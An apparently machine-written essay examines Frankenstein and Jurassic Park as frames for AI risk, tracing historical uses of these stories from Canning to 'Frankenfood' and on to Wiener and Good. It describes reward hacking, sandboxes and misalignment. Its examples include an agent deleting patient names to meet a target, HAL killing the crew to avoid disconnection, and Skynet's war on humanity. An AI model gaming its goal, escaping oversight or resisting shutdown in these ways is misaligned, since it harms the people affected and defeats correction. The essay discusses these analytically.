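# Frankenstein and Jurassic Park in the public debate about AI risk, and what the comparisons hide

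## What happens in the two stories, and what does it mean to use them as a frame?

Frankenstein and Jurassic Park are two of the best-known stories people cite to explain why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous. Mary Shelley published the novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* in 1818, and James Whale directed the most famous film of it in 1931. Michael Crichton published *Jurassic Park* in 1990, and Steven Spielberg's film followed in 1993. In both stories, someone creates life, fails to keep control of it, and people die. People who mention either story in a discussion of AI usually mean that the companies building these systems may create something they cannot control.

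Critics object that the stories frighten people and mislead them about how AI systems go wrong. Judging that objection requires some knowledge of the plots, and most people probably remember the film versions.

### Shelley's novel and Whale's film

Victor Frankenstein, a young man from Geneva, studies at the university of Ingolstadt and discovers how to give life to dead matter. In the 1818 text, available on Project Gutenberg, he spends nearly two years on the work in a room at the top of his lodgings. He takes his materials from charnel houses, the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse, tells nobody, and stops writing to his family. Small parts slow him down, so he makes the being about eight feet tall, and its size later helps to terrify almost everyone who meets it. He expects a new species to "bless" him "as its creator and source".

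In Shelley's novel, the creature opens its eyes on a November night, and Victor runs out of the room in disgust. He wakes from a bad sleep to find it at his bedside, muttering, with one hand stretched out towards him, and he runs again. When he returns the next day and finds the rooms empty, he claps his hands for joy. He then falls ill for months and tells no one what he has done. The creature does not escape from confinement, since nobody has locked it in.

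Shelley lets the creature tell the next part. He hides in a hovel beside a cottage, learns French by listening to the family inside, and secretly does them small kindnesses. He finds three books, *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch's *Lives* and *The Sorrows of Werter*, and takes Milton's poem for true history. He also reads Victor's laboratory journal, which he has carried off in a coat pocket, and learns how his maker felt about him. When he finally shows himself, the family's blind father receives him kindly, but the son comes home and beats the creature, who could kill him but does not, with a stick. Later the creature pulls a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shoots him. After this he kills for the first time, murdering Victor's small brother William, and plants evidence on a servant, Justine, whom the court executes.

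The creature confronts Victor on a glacier in the Alps. "I am malicious because I am miserable," he argues, and he asks for a companion of his own kind, with whom he promises to leave Europe for good. Victor refuses at first and suspects that the promise may be a trick, but he is moved and agrees. Months later, on an island in Orkney, Victor imagines a whole race of such beings and destroys the half-finished female. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and then his bride. Victor chases him to the Arctic and dies there, and the creature goes off across the ice, vowing to burn himself.

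The monster most people recognise, played by Boris Karloff, has little in common with the novel's creature, who reads Plutarch. Whale based his film on a 1927 stage play by Peggy Webling. His scientist, Henry Frankenstein, brings the monster to life in a tower during a lightning storm. Henry's hunchbacked assistant, Fritz, was sent to steal a healthy brain but dropped it and brought back a criminal's. The monster does not speak. Henry treats it gently until Fritz comes in with a burning torch and it panics. Henry and his old teacher, Waldman, mistake the panic for an attack and chain the monster in a dungeon, where Fritz torments it until it hangs him. Later it strangles Waldman as he prepares to dissect it alive, and escapes from the tower. It accidentally drowns a little girl during a game, and a mob burns down the windmill where it has taken refuge.

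Whale thus left his audience two explanations for the killings, a bad brain and bad treatment. Neither the bad brain nor the dungeon is in Shelley's novel. The bad brain changes the moral a good deal, because a more careful assistant could have avoided using a faulty part. People also confused the two main characters long before the cinema did. Within a decade of the novel's publication, some were calling the creature by his maker's name, so "a Frankenstein" can now mean either of them.

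### Crichton's novel and Spielberg's film

Crichton's story also began with a lone maker. In a screenplay he finished in 1983, a graduate student secretly recreates a flying reptile. Crichton found this version unsatisfactory. He reasoned that because genetic research is expensive and nobody urgently needs a dinosaur, the motive would have to be entertainment, so he changed the story to one about a company and a theme park.

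The novel *Jurassic Park* opens with an introduction on the biotechnology "gold rush" of the late twentieth century. LitCharts' *Jurassic Park*, an online study guide, summarises its complaint that thousands of laboratories work with no common goal, chase frivolous products and face almost no regulation. InGen, the company in the story, is part of this industry. Its founder, John Hammond, has built a park on an island off Costa Rica and stocked it with dinosaurs. His scientists grow them from ancient DNA found in insects trapped in amber, filling gaps in the genetic code with DNA from living animals, including frogs.

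Hammond's staff have several safeguards. They raise every animal as a female so that none can breed, and they make the animals dependent on lysine, a nutrient, so that none can survive in the wild. Electric fences surround the enclosures. Computers run the security system and keep a count of the animals that turns out to be wrong. When a series of animal attacks unsettles his investors, Hammond invites outside experts for a weekend to endorse the park. One of them, the mathematician Ian Malcolm, expects the park to fail.

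The park has already failed when the visitors arrive. The frog DNA has allowed some females to turn male, the animals are breeding, and some have reached the mainland as stowaways on supply boats. The staff know none of this. A rival firm, Biosyn, also wants the technology. According to LitCharts, Biosyn could make its own dinosaurs but would start years behind, so its employee Lewis Dodgson proposes to pay an InGen insider for the genetic material. The insider is Dennis Nedry, the park's chief programmer, who is angry that Hammond will not pay him for months of extra work. Nedry uses a hidden entry point in his own software to shut down security while he steals embryos. The fences go dead during a tropical storm, and a tyrannosaur attacks the visitors. Nedry is already dead when the engineers restart the system without noticing that the main generators are still off. Their mistake frees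 the velociraptors, the most dangerous animals in the park, when the backup generator gives out.

Small scavenging dinosaurs kill Hammond near the end, and the authorities destroy the island's animals. *Jurassic Park by Michael Crichton* (Johnston, 2019), a reference-work entry, classes the book as cautionary science fiction and points out that its ending hints at wider consequences of genetic manipulation. In the last pages, an unidentified pack of animals is moving through the Costa Rican jungle.

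Sean Guynes argues in *Michael Crichton's Jurassic Park Is a Terrible Masterpiece* (2022) that Crichton cares very little about the dinosaurs, except as thriller devices, and a great deal about how they came to exist. The plot partly supports him, since the unpaid programmer, the nervous investors and the rival's bribe are all matters of business. The dinosaurs' breeding is different, because Hammond's scientists might not have known what the frog DNA would do even with unlimited time and money.

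Spielberg and his screenwriters cut much of the scientific talk and softened Hammond, who survives and agrees that nobody should endorse his park. The film keeps the eggs but drops the stowaways, so cinema audiences mostly see fences that work until a bribed man switches them off. It earned over $914 million in its first run, more than any film before it.

### Analogy, frame and the claims inside an escape story

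An analogy carries features of a familiar case, the source, over to a less familiar one, the target. In the phrase "computer virus", the source is an infection such as influenza, and the target is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Several features carry over well. Both spread by contact, one careless person can pass either to many others, and isolating an infected person or machine helps. But an important feature of the program, that somebody wrote it, has no match in influenza.

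A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its features and so suggests a cause, a culprit and a remedy. Analogies are a common way to frame an issue. Calling malicious software a "virus" makes people think of hygiene and protection and overlook the programmer who committed the crime. But a frame doesn't need a comparison. One newspaper can present a flood as freak weather and another as the result of twenty years of neglected levees, and both can have their facts right.

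Someone who frames AI with Frankenstein or Jurassic Park is using an escape story, in which a created being gets out of its maker's control and does harm. Such a story implies several claims that speakers rarely state separately, and Shelley's and Crichton's novels don't support all of them.

| Claim in the stock version | What a listener may come to expect of AI | Where the books differ |
|---|---|---|
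| There is one creature | A single system with a lasting identity | Hammond's island holds many species, and they multiply |
| There is one maker | A scientist or founder to blame | InGen has investors, engineers, an unpaid programmer and a thieving competitor |
| A boundary keeps it in | Safety is a matter of strong enough walls | Victor builds no boundary |
| It escapes | Control ends at one dramatic moment | Victor runs from the creature; Crichton's animals reach the mainland unnoticed |
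| It has a will of its own | Resentment, ambition, a wish to be free | The dinosaurs feed and breed, and bear nobody a grudge |

The claim about a will of its own raises the problem of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives, feelings or character to something that may lack them. Readers of the novel can rightly attribute feelings to Shelley's creature because she wrote him as a person with a grievance. Judging whether a speaker may attribute that grievance to a computer system requires a rough idea of what these systems are.

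### The systems that people compare to the creature

Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue text, and then train further to follow instructions. Given a passage, a language model computes a probability for every word fragment that could come next. During training, a program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, and about 0.1 if it was 0.9. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions or more, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across all the text. Developers choose the text and the method, but nobody sets the internal numbers by hand, whereas Victor selected his creature's features one at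 a time.

Further training usually works with a reward, which is a score. The model produces an answer or attempts a task, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores the result. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is a number used to calculate these adjustments, and the procedure works the same way whether or not the model can enjoy it. The score is only a substitute for what the designers want, so a system may find ways to score well without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking.

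An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. It passes the goal to the model, carries out any command in the reply, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. An agent repairing software might open a file, run a test, get an error message and edit a line, repeating the loop hundreds of times. This persistence can look very much like determination, but some of it comes from the loop, which keeps calling the model until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit.

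Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The sandbox may have no internet connection, or one that reaches only a short list of approved addresses. This is the nearest thing in AI work to Hammond's fences, and the comparison is fair in that people design both barriers and can configure them badly. But an animal that gets through a fence has moved somewhere else, whereas an agent that gets past a sandbox has normally sent a command or a message to another machine, while the model itself keeps running on the same servers.

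Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. If a hospital tells an agent to shorten the waiting list and it deletes names from the list, the agent is misaligned, whether or not it feels anything about the patients. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The hospital's staff can still switch the agent off and restore the names, so they have not lost control of it. Escape stories tend to treat misalignment and loss of control as one problem, but Shelley separates them. Her creature is out of Victor's control from his first night, yet he means everyone well for a long time afterwards.

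Critics of the stories also make two separate claims. The first is that the stories make people more afraid of AI than they would otherwise be. Surveys and experiments can help test this, though a finding that the stories raise fear would not show that the fear is excessive. The second is that the stories misrepresent how AI goes wrong, which can be checked by comparing the plots with how AI systems have actually failed. One claim could be right and the other wrong. A story might scare people about a real danger, or it might leave them calm but watching for an escaped monster and missing less dramatic failures.

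## How did the two stories become warnings about business and biology?

British politicians were using *Frankenstein* to argue about policy within six years of its publication. They compared a people to the monster, and American lawyers later compared business corporations to it. Critics did not commonly apply the comparison to scientists' laboratories until the 1970s. The decisions that followed ranged from detailed rules to no action, and the comparison was rarely the main reason for them.

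### Enslaved people and corporations

George Canning, the British foreign secretary, made the comparison in the House of Commons on 16 March 1824. The House had resolved the year before to improve the condition of enslaved people in the colonies and prepare them for civil rights, at a pace that would protect the planters' safety and property. Canning was reporting on progress and, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, described a new government order for Trinidad. Under the order, overseers could no longer flog women or use the whip to drive men in the fields. Sellers could no longer split up families, and enslaved people could own property and buy their freedom.

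Thomas Fowell Buxton, a member who wanted faster emancipation, had proposed freeing the children of enslaved people. Canning replied that the prospect would make the parents' own lives intolerable. He also opposed sudden emancipation, claiming that an enslaved man had a man's strength but "the intellect only of a child". Freeing him at once, Canning argued, would be like raising up the creature in "the splendid fiction of a recent romance", whose maker gives it a giant's body but cannot give it "a perception of right and wrong".

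Canning had the plot wrong. Shelley's creature knows right from wrong and turns violent only after people have beaten and shot him, so an abolitionist could have used the same book to argue that cruelty was the danger. Canning may have been thinking of the 1823 stage version, in which the creature never speaks. He was also attacking a proposal that Buxton had just disowned. Buxton had interrupted to say that he wanted to free only the children, and Canning had replied that he was happy to hear it. Near the end of the speech, Canning asked members to avoid "exaggerated statements", since people in the colonies would read the debate.

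Ministers had drawn up the Trinidad order before Canning spoke, so the comparison did not create the government's policy, but it gave the House a reason to go no faster. In a debate two years later, which Hansard also records, one member still found the order "defective in some material respects". Parliament abolished slavery in most of the colonies in 1833.

I. Maurice Wormser, an American law professor, compared the corporation to Frankenstein's creature in the title of his 1931 book *Frankenstein, Incorporated*. Justice Louis Brandeis of the U.S. Supreme Court cited the book in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), a case about chain stores. Florida had introduced a licence fee of $5 for the owner of one shop, with progressively higher fees for each extra shop. Thirteen companies sued, and the Court ruled for them by six votes to three.

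In the *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), Brandeis explained how companies had grown so large. States had once limited a company's capital, and New York's limit was $2 million until 1881. New Jersey then offered looser rules, and companies registered there while doing business elsewhere. Other states dropped their limits too, because the limits lost them revenue and didn't stop companies from growing. By 1933, Brandeis wrote, 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth. He called this "the Frankenstein monster which states have created by their corporation laws".

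Brandeis's version fits its subject better than Canning's does because it doesn't require the corporation to have feelings or a plan. The makers in his version were dozens of competing governments, none of which could repair the mistake alone, and he described the results as "not designed by the states and long unsuspected". Nothing escapes in this version either, since the companies traded openly under charters that the states had granted. His remedy was also ordinary. He argued that a state that could refuse a company its charter could also charge it a higher fee, but his side lost the case.

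### The runaway-science frame

In a 1989 study of American arguments about nuclear power, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani named this way of talking "runaway". It was one of the "packages" into which they sorted the coverage, each with a central idea and a stock of images. The central idea of "runaway" is that people thought they could control nuclear power and found out too late that they could not. Its images include the genie out of the bottle and Frankenstein's monster. Gamson and Modigliani noticed that people who talked this way often sounded resigned.

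The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet turned the package into a general category for science debates, which he labelled "Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science". By his definition, people who use this frame present an issue as a matter of possible catastrophe and consequences beyond control. They may conclude that people should take precautions, or that it is too late to change course. Listeners who accept the first conclusion will want a rule, but those who accept the second have no reason to ask for anything.

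Nisbet also separates a frame from a position, since people on different sides can use the same frame. Canning used the image of a runaway creature to slow a reform, and Brandeis used it to defend a law that restricted big companies.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally make a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 many agreed to put off the riskiest experiments. In 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, discussed how to resume safely. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These ranked laboratories by their physical precautions, from P1, with the fewest, to P4, with airlocks, showers and treated waste. Harvard wanted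 to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper story that one of his secretaries noticed. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". According to Time's cover story *Doomsday*, he also said, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." A fuller version of the remark in Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, begins with contamination and infections, the dangers that the worried biologists feared.

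The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. Vellucci complained there that some people took his Frankenstein references for "a big joke", according to GBH News in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). He asked practical questions, including whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the research was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and pointed out that the city's sewers overflowed into it.

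Vellucci had proposed a two-year halt to the riskier work, according to the technology site Gizmodo. The council voted 5–4 for three months. Scheffler writes that this moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written that autumn by left-wing scientists in Boston, describes it as covering only P3 and P4 experiments. The scientists complained that the "less dangerous" experiments were continuing at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wanted a wider ban and had good reason to notice if they had got one, so their account is probably right.

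The council also set up a review board of nine citizens, none of them a research scientist. The members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and the Tufts University sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. They spent months questioning scientists, decided that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside their task, and reported on 21 December 1976. In 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let researchers work up to the P3 level if they followed the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules. It banned P4 work, required laboratories to write safety manuals and train their staff, and created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee them.

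Vellucci proposed a complete ban, but his amendment failed. He then voted for the board's proposals with everyone else, as Joseph Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed the research.

Vellucci's talk of a monster probably helped fill the hearing room, but it doesn't explain the rules. The NIH had already written most of them, and Harvard biologists had raised the safety question before he did. David Clem, a councillor at the time, told GBH News that handing the matter to a committee "neutralized" the grandstanding by slowing things down. The council could also act at once, because Massachusetts cities could forbid anything they judged a danger to public health.

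Congress heard similar warnings but passed no law. Joseph Califano, the federal health secretary, told a Senate hearing that he saw "no reasonable alternative to regulation under law", Time reported. Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, so the NIH guidelines did not bind them, and most of the country had no other rules that did.

Many scientists in Cambridge resented the local rules. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that they stopped him doing work that the NIH allowed. But companies came to see the rules as an advantage. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought", whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up when about 200 residents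 turned out to discuss the laboratory and officials considered a ban. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Even Vellucci changed sides. Before a public hearing in 1982, he told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes.

Genetically engineered bacteria did escape, in a sense, on 4 June 1982, when a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of them down a sink. The company assured the public that the strain was harmless, its president took samples from the sewers, and Biogen opened a larger plant in the city the following year. The accident was far closer to what Vellucci had asked about the sewers in 1976 than to his monster.

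Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified for regulation in 1976, told GBH News that he would have liked the rules to be stronger but still considers them a step forward for public health.

### "Frankenfood"

Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter that the *New York Times* printed on 16 June 1992. The lexicographer Grant Barrett (1999) reproduced the letter in *new term?*, a post to a mailing list on American English. Lewis was responding to an article in which Krimsky, the sociologist from the Cambridge board, criticised the Food and Drug Administration for exempting genetically engineered crops from case-by-case review. If companies wanted to sell such food, Lewis wrote, it might be time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". He took the torches and the castle from the films. In Shelley's novel, villagers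 drive the creature away with stones but never march on a castle by torchlight.

People had already used the name Frankenstein for food they disliked. Word Histories' *‘Frankenstein food’* (2022) cites a 1969 letter in a New York State newspaper that complained about "Frankenstein food technologists", when the target was industrial processing. Lewis's word spread quickly. A columnist used it in the Los Angeles Times' *Bionic Veggies* (1992) within a month, and by October the *Boston Globe* was running a feature on Lewis, which Barrett (1999) summarised in *Frankenfood*. Physics World describes "Franken-" words as catchy and as a way to provoke fear. The prefix also lets the speaker avoid naming a particular danger. "Frankenfood" therefore gives a laboratory nothing to test, whereas a reader of Krimsky's article could ask a testable question, such as whether a new gene might cause an allergy.

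The American government did not change course. The first engineered tomato went on sale in 1994, and the trade publication BioCentury's *Bringing 'Frankenfood' campaign to the U.S* (1999) reported that the American press and public had mostly ignored the European uproar over such crops. It said "Frankenstein" still meant Mary Shelley or Boris Karloff to Americans. In Britain, the farming news service FWi's *Dr Frankenstein in England's pastures?* (1999) noted that letters to newspapers repeatedly made the comparison. The European Union approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004.

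The word was available on both sides of the Atlantic, so it can't by itself explain why governments acted differently. British shoppers had another reason for distrust, because officials had told them for years that beef from cattle with mad cow disease was safe, then admitted in 1996 that people had probably died from eating it.

In October 1999 campaigners won a concession when the seed company Monsanto promised not to sell crops engineered to produce sterile seeds. Critics, who had nicknamed the technology "terminator", objected because farmers would have to buy new seed every year. That objection is closer to Brandeis's worry about powerful companies than to an escape story. Plants with sterile seeds can hardly spread out of control, and Hammond wanted his dinosaurs to be sterile as a safeguard.

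### Dinosaurs, a sheep and "grey goo"

Spielberg's film came out in 1993, a year after Lewis's letter, and made a different accusation. Malcolm, the mathematician, tells Hammond that his scientists were so eager to find out whether they could make dinosaurs that they never asked whether they should. According to The Conversation, which interviewed the media researcher Travis Holland about the film's influence, the film prompted viewers to ask whether anyone should revive extinct species even if the science allowed it. It also revived interest in palaeontology and drew people towards science. Few if any laws can be traced to the film, and the question of reviving extinct species is still unsettled, as a company called Colossal Biosciences is now trying to bring back the woolly mammoth.

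Cloning did lead to prohibitions. In February 1997, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. The clone, Dolly, had been born the previous July. Commentators immediately brought up Frankenstein and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Within two weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman. Congress debated a general ban for years without passing one.

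Lawmakers supported these prohibitions because they objected to copying a person, not because they feared a monster. Dolly was an ordinary-looking sheep who spent her life in a barn, and the prohibitions were not meant to keep her from escaping. Someone could object to copying people even if every clone were healthy and well behaved, as Huxley's obedient citizens are. Victor's story offers some support for this view, since he makes a person without considering what he will owe that person, but the stock version of the story leaves that part out.

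Crichton returned to the theme in *Prey* (2002). A company in the Nevada desert builds swarms of microscopic machines, and some escape, reproduce, learn and hunt people. The idea of runaway tiny machines was already familiar. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building things molecule by molecule, and in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he warned that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control and destroy the living world, a danger known as "grey goo". In *A Map of the Nanoworld*, a survey of the debate, Munshi, Kurian and colleagues report that Drexler later stressed that the easiest and most efficient systems could not run away like this. They also write that the scenarios had frightened the general population, but elsewhere they say the public had not yet discussed nanotechnology in any depth.

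In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a report on nanotechnology. The panel published it in July 2004, and Munshi and colleagues single out its warnings about health and the environment. The panel pointed to the lack of workplace standards and the risk that very small particles might enter people's bodies, by accident or on purpose. Scientists had done little serious research on whether such particles were poisonous, but manufacturers were already using them in cosmetics.

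## How did the stories come to be told about thinking machines?

Writers were predicting that machines would displace people more than a century before Alfred Vellucci warned Cambridge about Harvard's laboratory. In one of the earliest predictions, the machines neither escape nor wish anyone harm. Machines that turn on their makers became a stock plot in the 1920s. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a different danger, a machine that does exactly what its owner asked for. Politicians and journalists mostly borrowed from the stories about machines rebelling.

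### From Butler's letter to *The Terminator*

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who ran a sheep farm in the region. He applied the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published less than four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines.

Butler reasoned that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people shapes machines much as natural selection shapes animals. Pocket watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He concluded that people would become the machines' domestic animals. He expected the machines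 to treat people decently, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and argued that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves.

Butler was at least partly joking, since he also imagined a fertile marriage between two steam engines. But his argument doesn't depend on machines rebelling. In it, people lose control through improvements that each suit the person who makes them, without anyone ever deciding to hand control over. Electric fences like Hammond's in *Jurassic Park* would not prevent this.

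The Czech writer Karel Čapek supplied the story of rebellion in his play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot". Greg Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, translates the Czech word behind it roughly as "unwilling worker". Čapek's robots are living beings, made from an artificial substance that behaves like flesh. A company on an island sells them in huge numbers as cheap labour, and governments buy them as soldiers. A visitor who pities them persuades one of the company's scientists to make them more like people. The robots then organise and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek blamed the market, as Crichton did seventy years later. One of the play's managers protests before he dies that the directors never controlled production, because the whole world wanted robots.

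Isaac Asimov, an American who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of this plot. Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, quotes his complaint about a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which robots are created and destroy their creator. Asimov called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". He granted that knowledge is dangerous but argued that people should not retreat from it. He expected engineers to build safeguards into robots, just as knives have handles, staircases have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves.

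Isaac Asimov's safeguard was the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium. Its makers have strengthened its self-protection because it cost so much. Near the selenium pool, the robot's self-protection balances the order, so it runs in circles round the pool while the men's protection from the heat runs down. One of them walks into danger so that the First Law will override the other two.

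Asimov had replaced the rebellious robot with an obedient one whose rules interact badly. He was not the first to write a sympathetic robot. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) points out that Eando Binder's stories about a robot called Adam Link began in 1939. In the first, people wrongly blame Adam for his maker's death, and he learns why they fear him by reading *Frankenstein*.

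In the 1960s the British writer Arthur C. Clarke published a short story called "Dial F for Frankenstein". Engineers link the world's telephone exchanges by satellite, and one night every telephone on Earth rings. The engineers work out that the network now has as many connections as a brain and has become conscious. Like a newborn baby trying out its limbs, it disrupts banks, traffic lights and power supplies. The engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but it is too late. Unlike Shelley's creature, the network has no single maker and no grievance, and nobody had thought that the telephone system needed to be contained.

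Clarke also wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) with the film's director, Stanley Kubrick. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. Two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL reads their lips, and it kills everyone aboard except one of them. In Clarke's novel of the same title, HAL does this because the mission's planners had ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts, which conflicted with its basic function of reporting accurately. A reader of the novel can therefore blame the people who wrote HAL's instructions, though someone who has only seen the film could easily take HAL for a murderer saving its own life.

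In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the American military connects its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which decides in a fraction of a second that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It later sends a machine that looks like a man back in time to kill the mother of its chief opponent. Of the machines in these stories, Skynet comes closest to the stock version of Frankenstein's monster, and the film's metal skeleton became a standard picture for newspaper articles about AI.

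### Wiener's apprentice and the monkey's paw

Wiener, who taught at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued against the common belief that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, and that they could therefore always step in and change what it was doing.

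His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program gave each legal move a score, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × advantage in pieces) + (weight 2 × freedom to move) + …

The machine then played the move with the highest score. From time to time it also reviewed past games and changed the weights to better fit the winning ones. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat its programmer. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape" from their makers' complete control, but he meant only that a maker could no longer foresee the machine's moves.

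Samuel published a reply in *Science* the same year. He objected that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put into it. Both men had a point. Samuel had written every step of the learning procedure, but he had not chosen the final weights and could not have listed them in advance. Developers of language models are in a similar position, with vastly more weights.

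Wiener then raised the problem of speed. People may eventually understand a machine's methods perfectly well, but too late. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand up because his nerves don't signal where his limbs are. An operator may have a working switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it.

Wiener used Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to show what could go wrong in the meantime. In the poem, a lazy boy enchants a broom to carry water for him and forgets the words that stop it. The broom would have drowned him without any malice, just by doing its job. Wiener's modern equivalent was a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum output. Suppose it makes 1,000 bottles a day and he can sell only 600. After six months he has about 72,000 unsold bottles, even though the factory has met its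 target every day. Wiener expected such an owner to go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier.

The grimmest of Wiener's examples in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book named after the clay figure that a rabbi of Prague was supposed to have brought to life, is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". An English couple acquire a charm that grants three wishes, and the husband asks for £200. A man from their son's factory comes to tell them that machinery has killed their son, and that the company, without admitting responsibility, offers £200. They wish their son back, hear something knocking in the night, and use the third wish to send it away. Wiener took the moral to be that magic is "literal-minded". It grants what a person asks for, which may be neither what he intends nor what he should have asked for. Wiener expected learning machines to behave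 in the same way.

Norbert Wiener was most worried about war. Nobody had any experience of fighting with nuclear weapons on both sides, so a machine that learned when to launch them would have to learn from war games. If the games scored victory but not survival, the machine might win by their rules and destroy its own country. He therefore wanted people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired and not "a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now study the same problem under the name reward hacking. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, remarks on how closely his warnings match those made on the forum.

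Wiener's remedies follow from this diagnosis. A stronger wall would not help the bottle manufacturer, because his machine is already where he wants it. Wiener proposed that people check the work at intermediate stages, as a driver does, and said he would hate to ride in an automatic car that had no handle for taking over. For machine translation, he wanted an expert human judge to correct the output and so train the machine. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little use against dangers nobody had recognised. He also accused some enthusiasts, whom he called "gadget worshipers", of liking machines partly because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision.

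Wiener's choice of stories is open to criticism. The holy man in Jacobs's tale enchanted the paw to teach people a lesson, so it is less indifferent than Wiener suggests. Killing the son is about the cruellest way to deliver £200, and a machine with no interest in the family would have no reason to look for it. It would do harm only where harm raised its score or left it unchanged. Wiener's 1960 list of literal-minded magic also includes the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has sworn to kill whoever frees him from his jar, but that is a story about a resentful prisoner who escapes.

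Wiener still held the older fear. He wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer as machines improved, and he compared the problem to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have managed his less intelligent Roman master.

### Two academic uses of the stories

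In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, made the old fear more precise. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that this was so seldom discussed outside fiction, and wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Kubrick later consulted him about the computers in *2001*.

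Good's argument depends on each improvement making the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and no story could establish that. His condition that the machine be docile is closer to Wiener's worry about the purposes we give machines than to Skynet.

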